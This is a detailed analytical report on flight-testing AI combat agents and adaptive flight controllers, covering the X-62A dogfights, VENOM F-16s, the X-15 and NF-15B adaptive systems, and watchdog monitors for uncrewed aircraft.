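An agent that fights a simulated opponent receives the opponent's position as exact numbers, just as it did in training, but it now flies a real F-16. These flights therefore tested, with few other differences from training, whether the real aircraft responds to the agent's commands as the simulated one did. Ryan Hefron, the DARPA programme manager, reported differences from simulation, but DARPA's announcement does not list them.

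The X-62A may have made the gap between simulation and flight look smaller than it would be on an ordinary fighter. In December 2022 its simulation system was imitating an F-16. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lockheed Martin's Que Harris described agents sending commands to the jet as if to a simulated model of it. If that model resembled the one used in training, the jet was partly correcting its own behaviour towards what the agent had been trained on.

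### A crewed opponent

DARPA's agents flew again in April 2023. In September they spent two weeks in mock combat against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Two people aboard the X-62A watched its systems and switched between agents to compare them. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the school's students did much of the test design.

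The agents first defended, then attacked, and finally flew head-on at the other jet. Some fights started with the X-62A at a disadvantage. Starting with defence makes sense because the human pilot chasing the X-62A could control much of the distance between the two jets.

Officials said that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably the closing speed of two jets flying at about 600 miles per hour each. Defense News treats it as the speed of the jets themselves, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports Mach 2, but an F-16 can't sustain anything close to Mach 2 in a turning fight. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports a speed of more than 550 miles per hour for a later X-62A flight, which is consistent with 1,200 being the closing speed.

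At that closing speed, two jets on a collision course cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. If the safety pilot takes 0.4 seconds to react and the jet then accelerates sideways at 4 g, it moves about 35 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16, before the other jet arrives. The real distance would be smaller because rolling and pulling also take time. The safety pilot was therefore weak protection against a late mistake in a nose-to-nose pass, so the flight paths had to be far enough apart beforehand and the human opponent had to be ready to turn away.

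### Whether the 21 flights include the dogfights

Sources disagree about what the widely quoted figure of 21 flights covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the agents flew 21 missions before the dogfights began. A Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* places the 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone adds that they took place in three test windows. Defense News mentions tests in December, April and September, the month of the dogfights.

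The 21 flights therefore very probably include the dogfights. The confusion may come from accounts that give the total before the dogfights, as The War Zone's article does. Kohler gives the 100,000 changed lines of code as a total across the 21 flights, so they belong to the same period.

The number of flights with a live opponent is harder to determine. If DARPA's total includes all 12 flights of December 2022, April and September together had only nine. If it includes only the December flights with DARPA's agents, September could have had as many as 18, since DARPA reports multiple flights in December and there must have been at least one in April. Each flight could contain several fights. DARPA said that testing continued in 2024, so any later dogfights would add to the total.

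### A safety record without a score

Nobody has published the number of fights the agents won. Hefron told reporters that the results were classified, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials cited "national security" reasons. Valpiani said only that the agents "performed well in general".

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". The remark, quoted by DefenseScoop, is hard to use as a result because it is unclear whether he meant flights or simulations. He attributed the advantage to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI. The microsecond figure is also hard to use, because Lockheed Martin's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials issued a command every 20 milliseconds,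 much faster than a person but 20,000 times slower than Kendall's figure, and the jet then needs time to respond.

Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in 2024 that its agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. Even one loss in 600 fights would give a win rate of only 99.8%, and 18 flights could not have included anywhere near 600 fights. If the company counted wins and losses, nearly all of them must have come from simulation.

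The agents broke none of the training rules that Air Force pilots follow in mock combat, according to a statement that The Debrief attributes to Valpiani. Kohler reports that the test pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. These results mattered because the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Developers added one before the live flights, and also trained the agents to avoid collisions and to simulate firing only when the line of fire was clear. The flights are good evidence that agents can follow such rules in a real jet, at least in the situations the testers chose.

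However, an agent may have had help even if the pilot never used the switch. The safety trips can disconnect an agent automatically, and the aircraft might reach a limit on roll rate, for example, without breaking a rule of mock combat. None of these statements includes the number of automatic disconnections, which would be a better measure of how well the agents flew because automatic limits can act before a pilot sees any reason to intervene.

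Air Force Secretary Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while an AI agent pursued a crewed jet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. His flight shows how much risk the Air Force was willing to accept by then, but a single demonstration adds little to the test record.

### Closing too fast for a gun shot

The best-described difference between simulation and flight led Shield AI to limit its agent's closing speed. Shield AI concludes more generally that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one".

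Simulation can easily miss an overly aggressive approach, because a minimum separation doesn't limit how fast the aircraft close on each other. Suppose an agent closes at 400 feet per second and always turns away just before the 1,000-foot limit. It never breaks the rule in simulation, but if the real jet responds half a second later than the simulated one, it comes within 800 feet of the other aircraft. The people in both jets also have to go through each approach without knowing whether the agent will turn away.

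Engineers can train in a correction by adding a penalty to the reward. Suppose again that the closing speed *c*, in feet per second, may be at most a tenth of the distance *d* in feet. The penalty at each step could then be

0.001 × (*c* − *d*/10)

whenever *c* is above the limit, and zero otherwise. An agent closing at 350 feet per second from 2,000 feet away is 150 feet per second too fast, so it loses 0.15 points at every step until it slows down. The training algorithm then favours policies that slow down earlier.

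The same limit gives the agent more time to aim. An agent that closes at a steady 300 feet per second gets from 3,000 feet to 1,000 feet in under 7 seconds. One that follows the limit exactly takes 10 × ln 3 seconds, or about 11. This makes it plausible that precision and safety improved together, as Shield AI says they did.

### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA wanted Air Combat Evolution to let a pilot leave the close fighting to an agent while directing a larger battle from the same cockpit. For this to work, the pilot's trust has to match the agent's reliability. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in five fights out of 100, the ideal pilot takes over in only those five. A pilot who never takes over trusts the agent too much, and one who takes over in 40 fights gets little help from it.

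During the programme's first phase, the company SoarTech developed ways to model and measure this trust and tested a cockpit display that indicated how trustworthy the agent was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Air Force test pilots also flew many flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, where cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. The agent generated commands that a safety pilot carried out by hand, according to *Automating Flight Control*.

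The researchers tracked the pilot's head and eye direction, because a pilot who often looks outside is probably checking on the agent. DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance between disengagements. Both are indirect measures of trust. A very busy pilot may not have time to look outside, and a cautious pilot will switch off the same agent sooner than a relaxed one. The L-29 arrangement could also have raised trust, since a person was handling the controls and could refuse a dangerous command.

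In January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted a larger trust exercise in simulators, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A. In one live-flight experiment, nine pilots managed a mission while an agent flew their aircraft through nine dogfight scenarios. Researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task, and identified possible signs of trust measurable in flight. A sample of nine could show that the method works, but it was too small to show how fighter pilots in general would behave.

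Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, added a system that helps direct the pilot's attention. DARPA partly funded the work. Pilots did better at their tasks, reported or showed more trust, and had a lower mental workload. The better performance and lower workload are more useful results than the rise in trust, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. A stricter test would have the agent make deliberate mistakes and count how many the pilots caught.

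### Evading a missile

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, a test in which its agent flew the X-62A through a missile-evasion scenario. According to The Aviationist, it was the first time one of the company's AI systems had controlled the jet directly. Students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, which required split-second decisions and hard manoeuvres near the limits of the jet's permitted flight envelope. Lockheed trained the agent in a fast simulation and checked it in a more detailed F-16 simulator. The students then flew more than 100 test points.

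A test point may last only a minute or two, so it is hard to estimate the number of flights from this total. The Aviationist could not tell whether the team repeated the cycle of training and flight or went through it only once, though the company says its engineers tested updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft.

Lockheed claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", but the missile was simulated in flight as well as in training. If the missile model turns too slowly or loses its target too easily, the agent will succeed against it in both. The flights could test only whether the real F-16 flew the evasive manoeuvre as predicted. To judge even that, a reader would need to compare the predicted and measured results, such as how close the simulated missile came in each.

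The team also tried software that monitors how closely an agent's real flight matches its simulated performance. This could be the most useful part of the project. If a manoeuvre loses 1,500 feet in simulation but 1,900 in the air, the agent may still escape the missile. A count of successes would then hide the difference, but the software would show engineers that their model of the aircraft needs correcting.

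### Live infrared data

In the HAVE HEAT tests, flown in April 2026, the X-62A's agents had to work out where the other aircraft was, which most earlier X-62A tests had not required. They used data from Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the agents carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* identifies the target as a T-38, a two-seat jet trainer.

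Infrared data is harder to use than exact coordinates. A single infrared sensor measures a target's direction well, but it has to estimate the distance. If the target were standing still, the X-62A could estimate the distance by moving one nautical mile sideways and measuring how much the target's direction changed. A change of 6 degrees would put the target about 9.5 nautical miles away, while a measurement just one degree smaller would put it about 11.4 nautical miles away. A real target also moves, which makes the distance harder to estimate.

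It isn't clear from Kohler's official account how much of this work the agent did and how much the pod's own software did. His account also gives no number of intercepts, so the count of 27 may come from Lockheed Martin, which publicised the tests on the same day. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts and a definition of a successful intercept. Still, the tests were an advance on flying against a computed opponent, because errors in the sensor data could now affect the flight. The T-38 was a much easier target than an enemy fighter trying to hide its position or shoot back.

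HAVE HOLIDAYS ran alongside it in the same month. Engineers installed the outside developer's agent, tested the stronger safety rules and added computing hardware for processing sensor data. Kohler describes the programme as a way to reduce technical risk before later upgrades. The test shows that the parts can work together on one aircraft. Kohler does not report whether the agent ever tried to break a limit, so it is unclear how well the rules would stop an agent that did.

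### Agents in ordinary F-16s

The first agent-controlled VENOM flights took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2026. According to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and resumed control for the landing. DARPA calls the flights a milestone in building the means to test combat agents. The agents had not yet fully demonstrated basic flight operations, and DARPA did not claim that they flew combat against an opponent.

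A VENOM F-16 lacks the X-62A's simulation system, which can make the aircraft handle like a chosen model, so the agent has to work with the F-16's own handling. The crew may also be smaller. King describes a VENOM test pilot taxiing out alone, while the X-62A usually carries two people. A lone pilot has to watch the agent, the aircraft and the test plan at once, which leaves less attention for noticing trouble early.

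Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme for DARPA, said that VENOM agents would use the same sensors and communications as the operational fleet. He contrasted this with all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on combat autonomy, which used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. HAVE HEAT had used a live sensor three months earlier, although the Air Force did not reveal this until August. His contrast is more accurate if it refers to the complete set of sensors, weapons models and radios in an ordinary fighter.

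The flights are part of DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), on which the agency has spent more than $132 million. In the planned tests, agents will progress as human pilots do in training, from dogfights to single opponents at growing distances, then to two-against-two and four-against-four fights. Valpiani said a new pilot may need one to two years to become proficient in four-against-four combat. The agents will also face simulated missiles and electronic warfare, such as jamming.

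Fights between groups of aircraft pose problems that one-on-one fights do not. With four jets on each side, 28 pairs of aircraft could collide, compared with one pair in a one-on-one fight. An agent must also avoid attacking a target that its wingman has already chosen, and the two may have different information about where the other aircraft are. Good results in one-on-one combat are therefore only limited evidence that an agent will work well in a team.

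In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, DARPA's new programme manager, Patrick Highland, called the move from single aircraft to several the "planned evolution" of the tests. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step. Agents had flown such fights in December 2022, but only one-on-one and against simulated aircraft. As of early October 2026, neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have announced the start of the multi-aircraft flights or published results from further VENOM flights.

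### What the safety pilot keeps out of the tests

A safety pilot who can switch the agent off makes it possible to fly an uncertified one. Valpiani said in DARPA's 2024 video, quoted by The War Zone, that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. DARPA had planned to start with small aircraft but says the X-62A let it skip that stage, which saved a year or more.

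Having people aboard limits what an agent can try. Shield AI's rules for breaking off a fight set a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a gun did the most damage between 500 and 1,000 feet, so an agent trained there would have learned to value positions it could not take up against a crewed jet. A floor of 10,000 feet also rules out low-altitude fights, in which the ground limits both aircraft's escape routes. The team has to keep turns within what the crew can withstand, so the flights give no direct evidence about the harder turns an uncrewed jet might make.

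Testers can avoid part of this problem by using simulated opponents, against which an agent can safely practise at 500 feet in real air. But a simulated opponent leaves no jet wash and does only what the software allows. A live opponent removes both limitations, but the jets have to stay further apart. Neither kind of flight includes a close fight between real aircraft, which is what a gun attack in combat would be.

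The human opponents were also restricted, because they followed the same training rules as the agent and wanted everyone to land safely. An enemy might exploit the agent's habits, for example by flying at it repeatedly if it always turned away at the same distance. A cooperative pilot could imitate this tactic once somebody had thought of it, but would have to stop before it became dangerous.

Takeovers would also remove information about the most dangerous moments. If a safety pilot switches off an agent that is closing too quickly, nobody finds out whether it would have turned away in time. Engineers can replay the situation in simulation, but the answer then depends on the aircraft model they are trying to check. The pilots reported no takeovers in September 2023, so this did not affect the published dogfight results. The testers had limited the risk in advance through their choice of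 agents and starting positions, so the flight record also reflects those choices.

The crewed flights were still a useful test. They revealed the closing-speed problem, which simulation had missed, and the people aboard could explain what was wrong. The restrictions matter most when somebody uses the results to judge an aircraft that has no crew. DARPA's *AIR* describes a plan to develop agents on crewed F-16s and then transfer them to an uncrewed combat aircraft. In the VENOM flights described so far, a person handled the take-off and landing and was there to deal with any fault. The uncrewed aircraft will need other software or a remote operator for those jobs, and an agent's flight hours in an F-16 will provide little evidence of how well that software or operator performs.

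## Aircraft that learn or adapt while flying

The agents that flew the X-62A and the VENOM F-16s learned on the ground. A smaller group of controllers adapts in flight, usually to cope with damage or conditions that a fixed controller handles badly. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* cites the 1984 loss of a B-1A bomber as an example of an accident they might prevent. The wings changed their sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, making the aircraft too unstable for its control system to handle.

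### Correcting by comparison with a model

Most of these controllers use adaptive control, in which software compares the aircraft's actual motion with its intended motion and adjusts the controller to reduce the difference. The intended motion comes from a reference model, a short set of equations for how a fully working aircraft would respond to the stick.

Suppose a pilot asks for a roll rate of 20 degrees per second, and the reference model also gives 20. The controller multiplies the request by a gain, *k*, which starts at 1. Damage has halved the effect of the control surfaces, so the aircraft rolls at only 0.5 × 1 × 20 = 10 degrees per second. The error is 10, and the software updates the gain:

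new *k* = *k* + 0.001 × error × request

The first update adds 0.2. The table shows three updates under the same rule, for this request and for a request of 70 degrees per second.

| Updates | *k*, 20°/s requested | Roll rate | Error | *k*, 70°/s requested | Roll rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 3.45 | 120.8 | −50.8 |
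| 2 | 1.36 | 13.6 | 6.4 | −0.10 | −3.6 | 73.6 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 14.9 | 5.1 | 5.05 | 176.7 | −106.7 |

With the gentle request, the gain moves towards 2, which would cancel the damage exactly, even though the software never identifies what broke. With the larger request, the same rule makes the aircraft uncontrollable, so a rule that works in gentle test flights can fail in harder flying. Each update removes a share of the error equal to 0.001 × 0.5 × request², which is 20% at 20 degrees per second and 245% at 70. Anything above 200% leaves a larger error than before, in the opposite direction. After two updates at 70 degrees per second, the gain is negative, and the aircraft rolls slightly left when the pilot asks for right.

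The software can also raise the gain when a higher gain can't help. If the control surface has already moved as far as it can, the error stays at 10 and the gain rises by 0.2 with each update. After ten updates the gain is 3, and if the surface then regains its full effect, a request for 20 degrees per second produces 60. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) modifies the update rules to allow for how far and how fast the surfaces can move. Such limits had contributed to a fatal accident half a century earlier.

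### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 released at about 45,000 feet. It climbed above nearly all of the atmosphere and came back within about 12 minutes, so its tail surfaces went from powerful to almost useless and back. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive system that changed how strongly it corrected errors in pitch, roll and yaw.

An aircraft wobbles if its controller corrects too weakly, and starts to oscillate if the controller corrects so strongly that it overshoots. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) uses "critical gain" for the correction strength at which this oscillation begins. The X-15's system found the critical gain without needing to measure airspeed or air density. It raised the gain until the controls began a slight, rapid oscillation, then kept that oscillation below a preset size.

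The system flew 65 times and often worked well. During re-entry it damped out the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. It also coped with lopsided changes to the aircraft. When engineers coated one side of the horizontal tail with about half an inch of experimental material, the handling didn't change.

However, the method worked only if the system could detect the small oscillation. Looseness in the control linkages could hide it, so during re-entry the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum as the air thickened and the critical gain fell. A large or rapid stick command could also mask the oscillation by overloading the electronics, and the gain then rose even further. The control surfaces could move no faster than about 26 degrees per second, and when commands exceeded that rate, the corrections arrived late and kept the oscillation going. The same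 tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave the pilot with no roll control. This happened briefly on two flights.

Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. About a minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the probe, because it did not count as flight-critical. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin.

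The aircraft came out of the spin after about half a minute, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

NASA (2015) also traces the emergency to an electrical fault from an experiment, not to the adaptive system. But after the aircraft recovered from the spin, the adaptive system made what followed much harder to survive. According to NASA's 1971 report, the loss of damping and control let the motions left over from the spin continue until they broke the airframe. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction more directly to the loads from the oscillating control surfaces. They believe that Adams forgot to disengage the system when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have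 prevented the oscillation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the behaviour with detailed models of the aircraft and its controller, and proposed a replacement whose stability they could prove. The 1967 system was developed through flight tests and simulator studies, and its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was known before Adams flew.

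### Neural networks on the X-36 and NF-15B

The X-15's system adjusted one gain for each axis, whereas a neural network can adjust many numbers and link the controls in new ways, for example by adding a roll command to compensate for an unwanted effect of pitching.

In December 1998, Boeing flew adaptive neural-network software twice on the X-36, a tailless research aircraft, under contract to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The software was meant to compensate for damaged or faulty control surfaces. NASA's fact sheet says the flights proved the approach viable, but two flights are too few to show much about its reliability.

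NASA published far more about the NF-15B, a heavily modified two-seat F-15 that flew its adaptive tests from early 2006. Three small networks adjusted the commands in pitch, roll and yaw. They had 23 weights in total, and each network simply multiplied its inputs by the weights and added the results. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the rule that changed each weight *W* 80 times a second:

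change in *W* = −*G* × (*U* × *B* + *L* × |*U*| × *W*) × 0.0125

*U* is the error signal, *B* is the input that the weight multiplies, and *G* sets the learning speed. The term with *L* pulls the weight back towards zero to keep it from growing without limit.

To restrict the learning, the team made the software ignore errors inside a dead zone, set at 120% of the errors that appeared when they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator without any aircraft failure. They also capped the size of each weight, which limited how far the network could change a command. Further limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical computer, separately from the research computer that held the networks.

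In one set of tests, software froze the left half of the horizontal tail at its normal position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling back on the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The table gives their ratings for precise formation-keeping, which both had rated 2 before the failure.

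| Frozen tail position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

The network gave no consistent improvement. It improved the aircraft's pitch response, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But pilot B twice encountered a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Pilot A had learned to fly the damaged aircraft without the network, and his rating improved from 5 to 3. Both pilots had begun moving the stick diagonally without realising it, which may also have affected what the network learned.

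The engineers traced pilot B's problem mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into pitch. A larger value of another weight would have cancelled the harmful effect, but the software didn't change that weight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zone was there to keep the network from learning too much. A smaller one might have fixed the problem, but would also have made the network more sensitive to minor errors.

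The other tests made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the airflow. Bosworth measured how close the pitch control loop was to instability under these conditions. The table shows his figures converted to the share of its gain that the loop could lose before becoming unstable.

| Canard setting | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
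| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

These are the best results from the project, because they come from flight measurements and the benefit grew as the aircraft became less stable. At −1.50, the extra delay the loop could tolerate rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. According to Bosworth's summary slides, turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning, and the safety monitors disconnected the system only after very aggressive stick movements. The aircraft was also more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted, according to the slides, so the simulated failure was milder than intended.

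*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes a later attempt to improve the network. It gives much the same summary of the earlier flights, reporting potential benefits when damage made the aircraft unstable and little or no benefit when a control surface failed.

### Lockheed Martin's tests on the X-62A

In 2024 Lockheed Martin announced flights of its Smart Adaptive Flight Control Environment (SAFE) on the X-62A. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control*, the system corrects the aircraft's flight controls in real time, so engineers don't have to wait until it lands to adjust them. New Atlas' *New system lets X-62A aircraft adjust flight control behavior in the air* also describes the system as reconfigurable in flight.

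It is unclear what, if anything, SAFE learned. Lockheed says SAFE links with machine learning and with parameter identification, which means estimating numbers such as how strongly the tail turns the aircraft. Before the jet became the X-62A, it had flown with a similar controller that estimated how the aircraft was responding and redesigned its commands accordingly, without needing a neural network. Lockheed claims a "learn-on-the-fly" capability for SAFE, but places online learning to correct flight control errors in the "next iteration". SAFE may therefore have adjusted the controls on the announced flights without the full learning system.

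Lockheed gives no measurements. It does not state how many flights it made, which parameters changed or by how much, whether the aircraft had a simulated failure, or how often the safety trips disconnected the system. It also claims that SAFE can work with any aircraft's control laws, but tests on a single aircraft cannot establish this, especially when that aircraft was designed to imitate others. NASA's publications on the NF-15B are much more useful evidence because they report and explain the bad ratings.

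According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), Lockheed says its Have Remy tests, which came after SAFE, were the first in which an AI system directly controlled the jet, so it apparently does not count SAFE as such a system. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the SAFE flights as a test of an AI agent that learns in the air.

### Evidence that expires

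A flight test of a frozen policy provides evidence about the same weights the aircraft will use on its next flight, whereas an adaptive controller's weights may change during the test.

In flight tests of the NF-15B, a manoeuvre used to measure the aircraft's stability also changed the neural network in its controller. At a canard setting of −1.50, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, then repeated the exercise without resetting the network. During the repeat, the network's weights changed again and one reached its limit. The aircraft now followed its reference model more closely, but its margin against rapid oscillations had shrunk, so the first measurement no longer described it. Bosworth warns that continued learning could eventually have made the controls interact with vibrations of the airframe.

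Engineers can't solve this by testing every possible version of the controller. Testing only the highest and lowest allowed values of the NF-15B's 23 weights would take 2²³ combinations, more than 8 million, and the small altitude-holding network described earlier has about 4,400 weights. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical software could have different controllers after an hour of flying. To explain an accident, an investigator would need a record of each aircraft's weights.

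Engineers can instead gather evidence about the update rule. A proof might show that the aircraft stays stable for every set of weights the rule can produce, provided that the damage is no worse than a stated amount and the control surfaces can move as assumed. Engineers can then test whether those assumptions hold, including under large commands and with surfaces at their limits. This evidence still applies after the weights change, but only for the kinds of failure that the proof covers. Engineers also learn little from it about whether the aircraft will be pleasant to fly, which was the NF-15B's problem in roll.

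### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to keep the adaptation small. In the roll example, engineers could limit *k* to between 0.7 and 1.5 and test the aircraft across that range. But then the controller couldn't fully compensate for the damage. With *k* at 1.5, the aircraft would roll at 15 degrees per second instead of 20. On the NF-15B, one pitch weight often reached its limit, which may have kept the network from restoring normal handling. Limits on individual weights also don't exclude every bad combination, and the weight that contributed most to pilot B's oscillation was within its limit.

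NASA used a very restricted form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes the simple design, which engineers can analyse with ordinary stability margins. It multiplies the normal controller's gain by a number that usually stays near 1. The number rises when errors become too large and falls when rapid oscillations appear. NASA tested the design on an F/A-18 in 2013, and *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues) traces its development up to the Artemis I mission. The design is much easier to check than a network with thousands of weights, but it can't learn a new way to fly a damaged aircraft.

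Freezing the controller's weights before landing, or before another phase in which a sudden change would be dangerous, gives the pilot consistent handling, but the aircraft then can't adapt to damage that occurs during that phase. The weights may also be frozen partway between two good settings and work badly there. Going back to the original weights would avoid this on a healthy aircraft, but a damaged one might be unable to stay in the air without the adapted weights.

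An outside monitor can stop the aircraft from crossing a limit without knowing what the weights are, but it needs a recovery that works. The Guardrails monitor, for example, uses a model of an undamaged F-16 to predict a backup turn. Damage serious enough to need adaptation could make that prediction wrong, and the monitor might then act too late. Disconnecting the adaptive controller has a similar problem. In a test, engineers can switch off a simulated failure, but after real damage the pilot may be left with an aircraft that the normal controls can't handle.

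If an aircraft learns only between flights, engineers can examine each new version before anyone depends on it. But the aircraft can't adapt to new damage or an unfamiliar enemy tactic until after it lands, and engineers still have to repeat enough tests to find out what the update changed.

The accounts of the X-62A agents, Have Remy and VENOM described earlier contain no example of a combat agent retraining itself in the air, though secret programmes could differ.

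Retraining an agent in the air would also be much harder than adapting a flight controller. The NF-15B's software could compare the aircraft with its reference model 80 times a second, whereas an agent may get no feedback on a tactic until the fight is over. Lockheed's policies for the AlphaDogfight Trials needed up to a month of training, and reinforcement learning requires trying actions that may turn out badly. In combat, the agent would be learning from its enemy, who could fight badly on purpose in the first few encounters and change tactics once the agent had adjusted.

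## Uncrewed aircraft and trials with operating units

A safety pilot can look out of the window, notice that the aircraft is handling strangely and take control, even if nobody planned for the fault. An uncrewed jet has no pilot on board, so testers use several other protections, each of which covers only part of what a pilot would do.

### What replaces the pilot

The aircraft needs an autopilot that can fly it without the agent. Normally the agent sends the autopilot commands, such as a heading or a position to fly to, and the autopilot calculates how to move the controls. If the agent fails, the autopilot can still hold the aircraft level and fly it back to base. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft similarly separate flight software from mission software.

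A watchdog, a form of run time assurance, checks the aircraft against preset limits, such as a geofence, and can take control from the agent. The ground crew can also take over by radio, but the link may fail, so testers program the aircraft's lost-link behaviour in advance. The aircraft might circle at a known point for a few minutes and then return to base.

They also have to decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. Suppose the ground station sends a signal every second and a random 1% never arrive. A rule that acts after two missed signals in a row would trigger by mistake about once in every three-hour flight. A rule that waits for three would do so about once in a hundred such flights, but a jet can travel 700 feet in the extra second. Real dropouts come in bursts, for example when a banking aircraft's wing blocks the antenna, so false alarms would be more common than in this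 example.

Flight termination is the last resort, a separate command that deliberately ends the flight. Cutting the engine may not be enough, because a jet that glides ten feet forward for every foot of height it loses could travel about 33 nautical miles from 20,000 feet. If the system instead makes the jet fall immediately, the jet comes down about 4 nautical miles ahead, ignoring air resistance. Range staff have to keep people out of the area where it could come down, so empty land or sea is itself a safeguard.

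Testers may also send a crewed chase aircraft to fly near the uncrewed jet. The chase pilot can report smoke or unexpected traffic that the sensors have missed, but can't take over the jet's controls. Using a chase aircraft also brings back the risk of people being hurt in a collision.

### A watchdog between the agent and the autopilot

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the AlphaDogfight simulator, also developed TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments), a watchdog for live flights. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico et al., 2018) describes how it works.

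Before the flight, the test director sets the limits and chooses a response to each violation. In flight, the watchdog monitors the aircraft's telemetry and receives information about the surrounding world by radio from the ground. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog cuts off the agent and sends its own commands to the autopilot, such as one to fly to a holding point. The test director can then repeat the exercise, change it or move on to another. The ground crew must also be able to fly the aircraft through its ordinary control link.

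TACE therefore works much like a latched monitor, which gives people a chance to find out what went wrong before the agent flies again.

Engineers at Edwards Air Force Base put the agent and the watchdog on separate Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. If the agent's software crashes or uses up all its computing time, the watchdog can still act, but the two may still share a bad sensor. *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, a Johns Hopkins patent (Scheidt, 2016), describes a monitor with its own navigation equipment and radio, while the watchdog that Lutz and colleagues describe relies on the test aircraft's telemetry.

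TACE can also place the agent in a partly simulated environment. In one exercise at Edwards, two small Lynx drones searched for a ground vehicle that existed only in software. When one found the vehicle, it alerted the other, which flew over to join it but came too close and set off the watchdog. Each drone then broke off and flew to a different holding point, since sending both to the same point could have brought them too close again.

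The exercise depends on keeping the simulated vehicle separate from the real drone. The agent has to react to the simulated vehicle as though it were real, while the watchdog has to measure the distance to the real drone. The watchdog also relies on the radio link for information about other aircraft, so there is good reason to treat a lost link as a violation in itself.

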